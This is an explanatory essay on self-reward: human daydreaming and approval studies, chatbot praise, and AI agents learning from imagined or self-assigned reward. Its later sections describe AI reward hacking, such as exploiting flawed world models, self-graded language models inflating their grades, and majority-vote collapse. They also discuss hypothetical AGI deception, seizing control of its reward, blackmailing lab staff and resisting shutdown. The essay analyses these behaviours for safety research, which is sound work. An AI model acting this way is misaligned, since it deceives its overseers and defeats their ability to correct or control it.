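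The last experiment is the most relevant to innate drives. Eighty students who had gone at least four hours without food or drink ate dry, salty crackers. Half then drank as much water as they wanted, and the rest stayed thirsty. Each student imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a large glass of iced water. Among the thirsty students, blood pressure fell by 4.5 mmHg in those who imagined the water and didn't change in those who imagined the exam. Among the students who had drunk, it fell by 7.1 mmHg in those who imagined the exam and by only 1.6 mmHg in those who imagined the water. So a pleasant fantasy lowered blood pressure much only when it fitted what the person currently needed.

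Kappes and Oettingen conclude that fantasy lets people enjoy the future in advance, so they relax as if they already had what they wanted. This would be a mild human version of the toy agent's problem. But the experiment didn't test whether imagining water made the students less thirsty or led them to drink less afterwards. Given how thirst neurons work, imagining water probably didn't quench their thirst. A fall in blood pressure could mean that they briefly enjoyed thinking about something they wanted. So the evidence for reward, or at least relaxation, is stronger than the evidence for satiation.

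The experiments were small, and several results only just reached statistical significance. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a failed 2026 attempt, with more than 300 participants, to repeat a related 2012 study by Kappes and colleagues. That study was about mental contrasting, in which people imagine a good future and then the obstacles to it, so the failure doesn't refute the 2011 experiments, but it is a reason for caution about them.

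Lower energy also needn't be bad for the person at the time. PsyPost's *Positive fantasies about the future predict symptoms of depression* describes four studies by Oettingen and others in which people with more positive fantasies had fewer symptoms of depression at first but more later on. If the fantasies contributed to the later symptoms, the brain would have trouble learning from them because they came long after the pleasure.

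### Credit for work not yet done

People can also get real recognition too early, as when a student says they will read law journals every week and someone takes note before they have done the reading. *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) tested whether such recognition reduces the effort that follows.

Forty-nine psychology students wrote down two things they intended to do for their studies in the coming week. The experimenter either read the list or said it was there by mistake and would be thrown away. Students whose intentions were read acted on them on an average of 1.9 days, compared with 2.7 days for students whose intentions were not read (*d* = 0.60, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations). These figures were self-reported, so a second experiment measured how long people worked. Law students who had said they would make the most of educational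 opportunities were given a set of legal cases to solve. They worked for about 42 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their stated intention and 46 minutes if not (*d* = 1.10).

In a third experiment, having their intention noticed had no effect on students who didn't want to be clinical psychologists. Among the students most committed to becoming one, it cut the time they spent studying a therapy video from 39 minutes to 28. The difference is almost three standard deviations, but it comes from only 13 people, and an effect that large is hard to believe. Finally, 24 law students rated how much they already felt like jurists. Those who had told a group about their intentions felt more like jurists than those who had kept them private.

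Feeling closer to the goal and doing less for it is roughly what satiation of a social drive would look like. In these experiments, being noticed was apparently enough, even without praise. But the samples were tiny, and later work suggests that telling people about goals can help. Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019) describes experiments by Howard Klein and colleagues in which students repeatedly tried to move a slider on a screen to the right place. Those who showed their target to an assistant in a suit, introduced as a doctoral student, were more committed to it and did better. Showing it to the same assistant in casual clothes, introduced as a community college student, had no such effect. Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a semester-long study of 292 students and their grades.

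Klein thinks people worked harder because they didn't want someone they respected to think less of them. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Gollwitzer and colleagues studied identity goals, such as becoming a lawyer, and a slider score has little to do with a person's identity. *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* (Glessmer, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Lalot and colleagues that gives some indirect support to Gollwitzer and colleagues' idea. People who saw themselves as green generally intended to act accordingly, but not if they had already done a lot and believed most people shared their values. Approval may reduce effort when people feel they already have it and increase effort when they could still lose it. An experiment that varied both the type of goal and the status of the audience could test this.

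### Maladaptive daydreaming

Some people lose hours a day to fantasy, far more than the few minutes of work lost by the students in these experiments. Somer named this condition in *Maladaptive Daydreaming* (2002), a study of six patients at a trauma practice whose fantasies replaced human company or interfered with study, work or relationships. The fantasies lifted their mood, granted wishes and provided companionship. The patients seemed to have been imaginative children, and Somer concluded that painful circumstances had helped turn their imagination into a problem. Because all six were trauma patients, the study can't show how often trauma is involved.

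Maladaptive daydreaming isn't yet an official diagnosis, but a 2025 position paper, *Maladaptive daydreaming should be included as a dissociative disorder in psychiatric manuals*, proposes criteria for it. The daydreaming must take up at least an hour on most days for six months, and single episodes can last four or five hours. Typical signs include preferring the fantasy to real life, repeatedly failing to cut down, and getting short-term relief from feelings such as shame or loneliness.

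*Maladaptive Daydreaming* (Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz, 2022) gives the best estimate of how common the condition is. In a sample of 383 Jewish Israeli adults, 4.2% scored above the cutoff on a questionnaire. Some high scorers are only describing worries or ordinary distraction, so the researchers also interviewed 15 students who had scored above the cutoff, and nine met the criteria. Applying that 60% to the adult sample gives 2.5%. With so few interviews, the true share of high scorers who meet the criteria could easily be anywhere from a third to four fifths, which would put the estimate between about 1.4% and 3.4%. The estimate also assumes that high scorers in the general population resemble high-scoring students.

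People with maladaptive daydreaming say they find it very rewarding, at least while it lasts. In *Parallel lives*, a study based on 21 interviews, they described a parallel reality in which they felt deeply present. They can become attached to the characters they imagine. The joy may soon turn into shame at the time lost, according to *Differential diagnosis between maladaptive daydreaming and ADHD*, and the habit can leave them lonelier. Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz mention one sample in which almost half the people were unemployed and more than a quarter had attempted suicide. People who volunteer for such research may be worse off than most, and nearly all of those interviewed in another study had several psychiatric diagnoses, so it's unclear how much of this the daydreaming caused.

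Maladaptive daydreaming is as close as people seem to come to the toy agent, and each of the views has some trouble explaining it. A 2026 case report, *Navigating the diagnostic challenges of maladaptive daydreaming*, notes that people with the condition know their fantasies come from their own minds. So a fantasy can be rewarding enough to take over someone's day even when they know it is imaginary. Ainslie's theory predicts that stories people can change at will should become boring, yet these plots often develop over long periods, like a soap opera. He could reply that a long story builds up constraints of its own, or that the music and repetitive movement many of these people use help to keep it interesting. But a simple version of the theory, in which freely available fantasy quickly stops being rewarding for everyone, looks wrong.

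The third view provides a better reply. If a daydream relieves loneliness for an hour, the brain isn't making a mistake when it learns to repeat it. The harm comes later, perhaps as a missed deadline, and a critic may not connect it with the daydream. *Introducing the addictive daydreaming scale*, from December 2025, describes a similar course, in which daydreaming brings reward and relief at first, then takes up more and more time and displaces healthier ways of coping.

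### A missing check, a stronger echo or a worse reality

Heavy daydreamers might lack some check that limits everyone else, but no one has found evidence of this. They can tell fantasy from reality, and nothing suggests that imagining food can replace eating for them. If a check is missing, it is more likely to be a subtle one, such as the ability to learn that a pleasant thought brings no real reward. Researchers could test this by repeatedly pairing a pleasant imagined scene with a disappointing result and measuring how soon people stop choosing it. If heavy daydreamers lack this ability, they should be slower to stop, even when the scene is new to them and unrelated to their usual stories.

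A more plausible explanation is that heavy daydreamers get a stronger echo of the real reward when they imagine it. Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz think most people can't daydream so immersively, and most people in their samples scored near the bottom of the questionnaire. In Byrnes's formula, someone whose imagined admirers produced nearly as much arousal as real ones would get far more than a faint reward. Yet some people daydream just as immersively without distress or harm to the rest of their lives, so the ability alone can't be enough to cause a problem. To test for a stronger echo, researchers could have heavy daydreamers and others imagine the same short scene of being praised, then compare their arousal and how much they wanted to do it again. They would need a second comparison group of immersive daydreamers who have no problem.

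Others may have less to gain from reality. A lonely person who expects rejection compares the daydream with a party they would probably hate. If this is the main cause of the daydreaming, a new friend or a better job should reduce it, even if the person's imagination stays just as vivid, and losing that friend or job should bring it back. Following people for several years could show which changes first, their circumstances or their daydreaming.

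As I read the evidence, existing studies mostly recruit people who already have the problem and can't separate cause from effect.

None of the three explanations can be ruled out yet, and they could easily work together. A vivid imagination could make daydreams rewarding, while an unhappy life offers few other rewards.

The strong urge to return to the fantasy is good evidence that it is rewarding. It is less clear that the fantasy satisfies the need for company, because the loneliness comes back and may get worse. Some of the relief may also be distraction, since any absorbing story takes your mind off your troubles. If imagined company does more than distract, a daydream about being loved should relieve loneliness better than an equally absorbing one about exploring an empty planet.

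### Praise from a chatbot

A companion chatbot's kind words appear on a screen, so the user perceives them rather than imagining them. A brain that checked only for that difference would not discount the words, even though there may be no one who actually admires the user. If praise were rewarding only when someone truly approved, a chatbot's praise should have no effect, and if the user only had to believe that someone approved, it should have little effect on users who know they are talking to a machine.

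*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 people received sympathetic replies written by AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human had written them. So belief affects how much kind words are worth, as with the letter meant for someone else. The check, if there is one, responds to what people believe about the writer and can't detect whether an admirer exists, since AI wrote all the replies.

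Kind words from a machine can still help for a while, even when people know it is a machine. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Watching YouTube videos didn't reduce it, which suggests that the chatbot did more than distract people. The benefit recurred over a week of use, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of it.

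In a longer trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier findings, because someone can feel less lonely after a conversation without their social life changing over three weeks.

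Heavy chatbot use may have different effects from lighter use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, varying whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how having one compares with having none.

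Loneliness scores measure the approval drive only indirectly. Researchers could learn more from the proposed experiment comparing imagined praise, a letter and praise in person if they added a group praised by a chatbot and a group given no praise. If the chatbot's praise felt good but people were still as eager to show their work to someone new as those who got no praise, it would have rewarded them without satisfying the drive. If they no longer bothered to show their work, simulated approval would have replaced the real thing, even though they knew nobody had admired them.

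## Whether a brain-like AGI could lack these checks

Even someone who daydreams most of the day eventually has to stop to eat and sleep. A brain-like AGI would have no stomach, and its only innate drives would be the ones its programmers gave it. Whether it could end up like the toy agent depends on how many of the human checks come with any brain-like design rather than only with an animal's body.

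Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and Byrnes expects it to use a form of reinforcement learning that no one has invented yet. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he counts himself among a small group, including Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver, who think AI research will return to agents that learn from reward.

### Drives without a body

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill however they like. For example, an AI such as AlphaZero learns to win board games if its programmers reward it for winning, but if they reverse the sign of the reward, it becomes just as good at losing.

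Animals evolved hunger and fatigue because those without them died. Programmers don't have that reason to build them into an AGI. A computer gets electricity whether or not it has done anything useful, and its owner would like it to work all night. Daydreaming might therefore have no downside that the system's reward function could register.

Byrnes doesn't think intelligence requires a whole body. He mentions Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet. He adds that programmers can code virtual hormones if hormones turn out to matter. They could presumably also code a virtual hunger that only finished work relieves, but they would first have to see a need for it.

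A machine could easily lack signals from the body, which are the first view's check. It could also lack the fourth view's check, because in a simple reinforcement learner the thousandth identical reward counts as much as the first. Marking imagined things as imagined and learning from disappointment seem more likely to carry over to a machine. Any system that plans has to distinguish what has happened from what it is only considering, and any system with a critic learns from its wrong forecasts.

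### Why designers might reward thoughts

An AGI could reward itself by imagining things only if its thoughts could trigger reward. Designers could try to prevent this by rewarding only what the system visibly does, as almost all existing reward functions do. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" and argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that they would teach a powerful AGI to deceive people. Engineers can punish only the lies they catch, so the system learns to avoid getting caught. Setting traps for it wouldn't remove its motive to deceive. Byrnes compares the system to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes but will still walk out if a riot leaves the guards dead and the gate open.

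People sometimes behave well even when nobody could ever catch them. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a supernatural being offers Byrnes a small bubble tea for his spouse if he destroys a planet of happy aliens. The aliens are too far away for anything about them to ever reach him, and no one would know what he had done. He would refuse, and he thinks this is because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant, as real and immediate as stubbing a toe. A designer who wants an AGI to care about people it will never meet has a good reason to copy this kind of reward.

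Byrnes also gives a practical reason in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He argues that an AGI would need many reward signals per second to guide its thinking, while feedback from people is slow and expensive. A purely learned reward would be only as good as the learned model behind it. He suggests a compromise like the one he sees in the salt-deprived rats, which combines a learned forecast with information from the body. If designers copied the forecast but supplied no substitute for the information from the body, the system's reward would depend entirely on its own thoughts.

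Internal rewards can be useful. In simulations from *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), after a caregiver stopped rewarding agents, a learned internal reward kept them from unlearning what the caregiver had taught them.

### Choosing thoughts and judging them

Byrnes argues that a brain needs one part, here called the judge, to estimate how good a thought or plan is, and another, the chooser, to look for thoughts that the judge will score highly. Both parts benefit from learning, but they need separate training signals, because the judge should become more accurate and the chooser should get better at finding high scores.

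Suppose the score is *q* + *b*, where *q* is the judge's reading of the thought and *b* is a setting inside the judge. The chooser's best strategy depends on what its training can change:

- If it can change both the thought and the judge, it raises *b* without limit.
- If it can change only the thought, it looks for the thought with the highest *q*.

With a shared training signal, any thought would get an enormous score, so the system could reward itself without a pleasant daydream. Byrnes points out that a theory of the brain has to explain why this doesn't happen to everyone within five minutes of birth, and separate training would explain it.

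But the toy agent starves without altering its judge, because the judge gives the daydream a higher score than the meal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in for the true reward "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. The toy agent's judge fails this test, because switching from cooking to daydreaming raises the score but leaves the agent without food.

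Even if a better judge makes fewer such mistakes, a chooser that searches longer will find more of them. Suppose one daydream in 10,000 scores higher than any real plan. Someone who tries 100 daydreams has about a 1% chance of finding one. A machine that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and the reward will then lead it to repeat that thought. A machine could run much faster than a brain, and its copies could share what they found.

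Similarly, an AI trained with a tool that reads its thoughts may learn to have thoughts that the tool misreads. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* calls the method a very bad idea for language models for this reason, but he thinks a brain-like system would avoid the most obvious version of the problem. Reward couldn't directly reshape the concepts that the tool reads, just as wanting cash doesn't make people see it in an empty wallet.

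A week after publishing the post, Byrnes added in a correction that if the system happens to think of a deceptive plan that the judge misses, reward will make it repeat that plan. The system may also arrive at such a plan gradually, if partly hidden plans earn some reward. The same seems true of a daydream that the judge overrates. Separate training stops reward from creating such a thought directly, but doesn't stop the system from returning to one it has come across.

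He thinks people also get around their own judges. In his view, many autistic adults find their innate reactions to other people overwhelming, and have learned since childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid triggering those reactions. They still know when someone is angry with them. This is only his interpretation, but it illustrates how someone could have accurate beliefs while their judge rarely responds to those beliefs.

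*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies a simpler case, in which language models grade themselves and the grades affect their reward.

### Whether the makers would notice

An AGI that spent all its time daydreaming would be useless, so its makers would probably notice within hours and, if they wanted to sell it, fix the fault. Byrnes also points out that a reward signal stuck at a very high value would make thinking and planning impossible, since the system would have no reason to drop one thought for another.

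A small, steady bias would be much harder to see. Suppose an AGI runs a health charity and can hand out mosquito nets, worth 0.70, or open a clinic, worth 0.65. Picturing grateful patients adds 0.10 to the clinic's score, so the AGI opens the clinic. With each such choice, the charity loses about 7% of the good it could have done. Its staff see a hard-working system and a busy clinic. To detect the bias, they would have to know that the nets were better, and they may be using the AGI because they can't work that out themselves.

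Fixing the visible failures could even hide the rest. Byrnes writes that companies know how to train away really obvious misbehaviour, such as the lies told by OpenAI's o3 model, and he worries more about misbehaviour they can't see. If engineers corrected every run in which the AGI stopped working, they would still miss any daydreaming too brief to delay its work.

If Byrnes is right that many people reward themselves with imagined approval thousands of times a day, the habit is nearly universal and has attracted very little attention. People with this habit still run hospitals and build bridges, so the danger shouldn't be exaggerated. But their daydreams compete with hunger, fatigue and boredom, and an AGI might lack those checks.

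### Whether learning would correct it

Herd replied to O'Reilly that a critic sophisticated enough to value abstract things can also learn when they lead to nothing. This should apply to machines as well as people. An AGI that imagined a finished bridge and then found no bridge would lower its estimate of the value of imagining it. It might learn this faster than a person, because it could keep exact records of what followed each thought.

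But the critic has nothing to correct if the reward function itself gives reward when the AGI pictures the bridge, just as with an innate approval drive that responds to thoughts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes warns that learning tends to fit an AGI's motives to its reward function too well, so that the AGI exploits the function's errors. His example is an AGI that gets positive feedback from people by kidnapping their families.

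He considers stopping the learning at some point, and thinks people's compassion works a little like this. The predictor that recognises other people learns only when there is a face, voice or touch to detect, so people don't gradually learn that harming an absent friend brings no punishment.

With the same arrangement, an AGI could imagine happy people all day without its predictor ever learning that they weren't there. If it worked mostly with text, it might also seldom get the input that would switch the learning back on. Designers would have to choose which lessons the system could unlearn, and Byrnes has no neat solution. Too much learning encourages the AGI to exploit errors, while too little can make its motives depend on accidents of its early training.

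### Whether a planner would prefer a pretence

A more basic objection is that a planner has no reason to choose a pretence. Byrnes describes a reward learner as an agent with desires, plus a simple process that edits those desires whenever a reward is larger or smaller than expected. The agent plans using its current desires. If it wants drowning people to be safe, it can compare a plan to rescue them with a plan to imagine rescuing them, and see that they would drown under the second plan.

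Knowing that an act would bring a large reward doesn't necessarily change this. Byrnes has never tried cocaine. He is sure it would cause very intense feelings, but he is almost indifferent to the idea of taking it because his predictors have learned little from reading about it. Blocking may also help, since a child learns that sweets predict reward long before learning about the brain signals involved, so the signals themselves don't become attractive. Byrnes therefore thinks an AGI is more likely to have a "weak wireheading drive" (wanting more reward, other things being equal) than a "strong" one (caring about nothing else).

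This is a good reason to doubt that an AGI would deliberately give up its aims for a fantasy. But people rarely plan to daydream, and reward can create habits that nobody planned. Byrnes used to take out his phone to check Twitter, and after a while he reached for it without knowing why. An AGI could similarly start picturing successful rescues whenever it had a spare moment, even if it would reject the habit when asked. The comparison with cocaine doesn't help here, because a system that thinks about the future is already trying out imagined success all the time.

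As with the imagined Sally, much depends on whether credit for the reward goes to the people in the thought or to the act of picturing them. Byrnes expects it to go mainly to whatever comes just before the reward. That is usually food for a hungry animal, but for an AGI rewarded for its thoughts it is a thought, so the credit could go either to the people or to the act of picturing them.

A plan can also seem good or bad depending on how a system thinks about it. An AGI might favour the clinic because it dwells on the grateful patients and not on the cost. This involves no pretence, so even a planner that rejects every outright fantasy could make this mistake.

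A planner that noticed the habit could also work against it. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the reward from opioids, because they prefer the life they have planned. An AGI that wanted real people to be safe might likewise ask its engineers to remove the reward for imagining them safe. That would make a complete collapse less likely, but the AGI might miss a small bias as easily as its engineers might.

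### Idle or dangerous

Byrnes thinks a self-rewarding AI could be dangerous before it starts rewarding itself, though he sees some truth in picturing it afterwards as someone on a drug high, who is in no state to take over anything. An AGI considering whether to wirehead would realise that people would soon shut it down and repair the fault. It could get more reward by first making sure that nobody could interfere, perhaps by seizing control of its surroundings or building another AI to guard it. Alternatively, he suggests, a copy that had escaped onto the internet could blackmail laboratory staff into setting the reward to its maximum.

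Other researchers reach similar conclusions about agents that aim at reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that gets a large reward when people are satisfied with the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can disprove this. It then has a reason to take control of the reward, which would no longer show whether people are satisfied. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the extreme case, in which an agent neutralises every intelligent threat to it, including people, and gives itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence.

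These arguments apply less directly to imagination. An AGI that rewards itself by thinking doesn't need to seize a button or threaten anyone, only to keep running with its present settings. That could still bring it into conflict with people, since engineers might switch it off or retrain it. But to resist them for the sake of imagined reward, it would have to want to preserve that reward, expect them to interfere and plan well ahead. An AGI that had merely drifted into the habit of imagining rewards might never form such a plan. If its wireheading drive were weak, its concern for people would also count against harming them.

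An AGI that protects its daydreams by force therefore seems possible but less likely than one that fights over a reward button. A more likely danger is an AGI that works hard but misjudges how well things are going. Suppose it manages medicine supplies for several hospitals, and part of its reward comes from believing that patients are well. It could learn to check less often on the wards that tend to send bad news, much as a person might avoid opening a tax file. It could do this without imagining anything it knew was false or wanting to harm anyone. The staff would replace an AGI that did nothing all day, but they might keep trusting this one until a ward ran out of medicine.

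## What happens in AI systems that learn from imagined or self-assigned reward

Two kinds of existing AI system learn from reward that they partly generate themselves. Some game-playing agents and robots practise in a simulation they have learned, where a learned predictor scores them. Some language models get reward for answers that they grade highly themselves or give with confidence. Both kinds reproduce part of the problem, though neither is a brain-like AGI. Both have sometimes received high scores while performing poorly.

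### Practising in a learned simulation

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its training has four steps, which run side by side and repeat:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. A world model trains on these records. It learns to predict the next situation, the reward and whether the game will end.
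3. Starting from a recorded moment, the world model imagines up to 16 steps. A network called the actor chooses the actions, the reward predictor scores each step, and the critic accounts for reward beyond the last one.
4. The actor trains to get higher imagined scores, then plays the real game again.

Suppose the reward predictor wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for standing beside a yellow wall. The actor learns in imagination to stand there, then does so in the real game and gets no reward. That result goes into the records that train the predictor. The critic also trains partly on real records, though imagined ones count about three times as much.

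Unlike the toy agent, which chose imagining a meal over eating one, this agent can't prefer imagining to acting, because imagining isn't one of its actions. The programmers decide how much imagined practice it gets, and the reward strengthens the moves it made in the imagined game. But the agent can still learn moves that earn reward only in the imagined game.

### Fireballs that never come

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes this happening in a level of the game Doom where monsters throw fireballs and the player only has to stay alive. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. The agent then trained entirely inside the network's version of the game, where it could survive for at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute. To solve the level, it had to survive for an average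 of more than 750 steps in the real game.

In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Nothing like this works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent could read the network's internal state, which was like having access to the game engine's memory, so it could look for ways to manipulate the simulation.

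They made such tricks less reliable by adding randomness. The network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less likely ones occur.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the imagined game | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
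| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game. The agent trained at the lowest temperature did slightly worse than that, despite a nearly perfect record in the imagined game. This happened partly because, with so little randomness, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn, and not just because it cleverly exploited the imagined game.

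With the randomness set to 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent solved the level, although its scores in the real game varied widely (±556). At 1.30, its real scores were lower but varied much less (±139). Ha and Schmidhuber warn that too much randomness makes the imagined game too difficult for the agent to learn anything. The simulation never improved because it received no new data from the real game after the random recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to require returning to the real game repeatedly, as DreamerV3 does.

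### Values from places that don't exist

Real experience doesn't correct every mistake. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* with Borderworld, a grid of 42 by 42 squares. Reaching a goal in the middle gives a reward of 1, and the agent can never enter the border squares around the edge. They gave the agent a world model whose only flaw was that it let the agent imagine stepping into the border. They also gave every square, including those in the border, a starting value of 1.

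For example, suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. For an agent beside the border and 20 steps from the goal, heading for the goal is worth about 0.14. Stepping into the border seems to be worth 0.9, because the imagined step leads to a square valued at 1. The agent therefore pushes against the border. It never gets in, so real experience never lowers that square's value, and further imagining spreads the false value to real squares nearby.

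Aminmansour and colleagues ran the agents for 250,000 steps. Three of their methods moved the values of real squares towards those of imagined ones. Agents using these methods improved slightly at first, then stalled, and gave high values to the real squares near the border. Agents using two other methods, which moved values only towards those of real squares, did much better.

The researchers had designed Borderworld to go wrong, so their tests on three standard tasks are more informative. In these tests, the world models learned from data and made errors of their own. On two of the tasks, imagining made the three vulnerable methods do worse than an agent that learned only from real experience. On the third, balancing a pole, two of the three did better than that agent. Letting the world model keep learning during play helped some methods but didn't change the general pattern.

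If an agent's estimate of a place's value is too low, the error can be especially persistent, because the agent avoids the place and never collects the data that would correct its model. Similarly, someone who won't open a tax file can't find out that they owe nothing.

This limits how much Herd's proposal can explain. Experience can correct a daydream about dinner because dinner either comes or doesn't. But if someone imagines impressing a cartoon character, no later event will show that the approval is missing, so the imagined approval could keep its value for as long as the border squares do.

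### Why current agents don't collapse

Despite these problems, training in imagination now works well. According to *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), the leading methods improve their policies on imagined sequences scored by a learned reward model, without using the real environment during those updates.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) went further with Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft without any practice in the real game. From 2,541 hours of recorded human play, it learned to predict the video, then the players' actions and rewards. Finally, it practised in its own simulation. When tested in 1,000 real games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated people made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer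 4 also did better than it had before its imagined practice, so what it learned in imagination carried over to the real game.

Several design choices probably kept Dreamer 4 from failing as the Doom agent did. Its world model and reward predictor stay frozen during the imagined practice, so the agent can't raise its score by changing them. A penalty keeps the agent's behaviour close to what it learned from people, so it rarely reaches situations very different from those in the world model's training data.

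Two other choices guard against something like wishful thinking. First, the world model is not given the agent's task, so the task can affect its predictions only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the model might learn from the recordings that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and predict diamonds whenever the task was to find them. Second, the model trains on a general sample of the recordings. Training on selected successes could have made its predictions too optimistic.

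The simulation still has errors. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, but items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Other systems draw on real experience more often. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, describes DayDreamer, whose robots keep updating their world model with experience from their latest behaviour. World-VLA-Loop also sends new attempts back to its world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that arise only after the policy changes. Researchers may also decide not to use a poor simulation's rewards at all. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trained no reward model for one of its world models because that world model wasn't accurate enough for optimising a policy.

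Predicting only a short way ahead also helps keep predicted rewards close to actual ones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between the two on one task, probably because its agent predicted only a few steps and replanned after each step.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason not to expect a perfect simulation, or world model. It calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the reverse of their real-world order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when an agent has a large set of policies to choose from, but it also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of the problem. Current agents therefore probably have exploitable world models too, and do well because they rarely encounter the errors during training or because real-world feedback corrects them in time.

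### A language model that sets its own reward

In the self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting, a model could get reward just by saying its work was good. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They also scored every answer with an outside measure. For summaries, this was the overlap with a reference summary, so a score of 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right.

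Each model trained for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the control condition, it gave only an answer, and the outside score was its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, its own grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting prove that a model in the last condition gets the most reward by always grading itself 1. If its summaries deserve a grade of 0.20, giving them a 1 instead of an honest grade raises its reward by 0.80 every round.

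Llama's results on summaries came close to this prediction. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suspect that models have a stronger incentive to inflate their grades on ambiguous tasks, where doing the work doesn't reliably earn a good score.

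When the grades had no effect on reward, the gap fell to about 0.55 for summaries and was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and reviews. So the link to reward caused much of the inflation, but the models still overrated their summaries without it. The honest condition did not reward them for grading accurately.

Inflated grades didn't always come with bad work. Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while overgrading itself. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, perhaps because training rewarded the answer and the grade together. When a poor summary was followed by a grade of 1, the reward reinforced both.

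This is more like a chooser altering its own judge than like the toy agent's daydream. The reward trained the grade directly, so the grade could rise regardless of the answer's quality. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would train the chooser and the judge separately, it wouldn't have this particular fault. These models also had no innate drives, and each round was separate. Africa and Ting add that more capable models might inflate their grades even without a reward for it, if they realised that good grades could affect whether they were deployed.

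### Confidence and majority votes

Other researchers have deliberately trained models on their own judgments, because correct answers are expensive to collect and may be unavailable for the hardest problems. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for being certain of its own output. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used a similar reward and reported better reasoning.

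*TTRL* (2025) used majority voting instead. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. The early gains can be large. One maths model's majority answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2% correct on a standard test.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also trained a maths model by majority vote. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high on new problems as before training. On two of three training sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, it peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on the correct answers kept improving.

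The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues found that the model had begun to produce almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes this reward. If a model tries to solve a question and 60% of its attempts agree, its average reward is 0.6. If it answers "0" to everything, all its attempts agree and the reward is 1. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote did give "0" as its final answer, even after correct reasoning.

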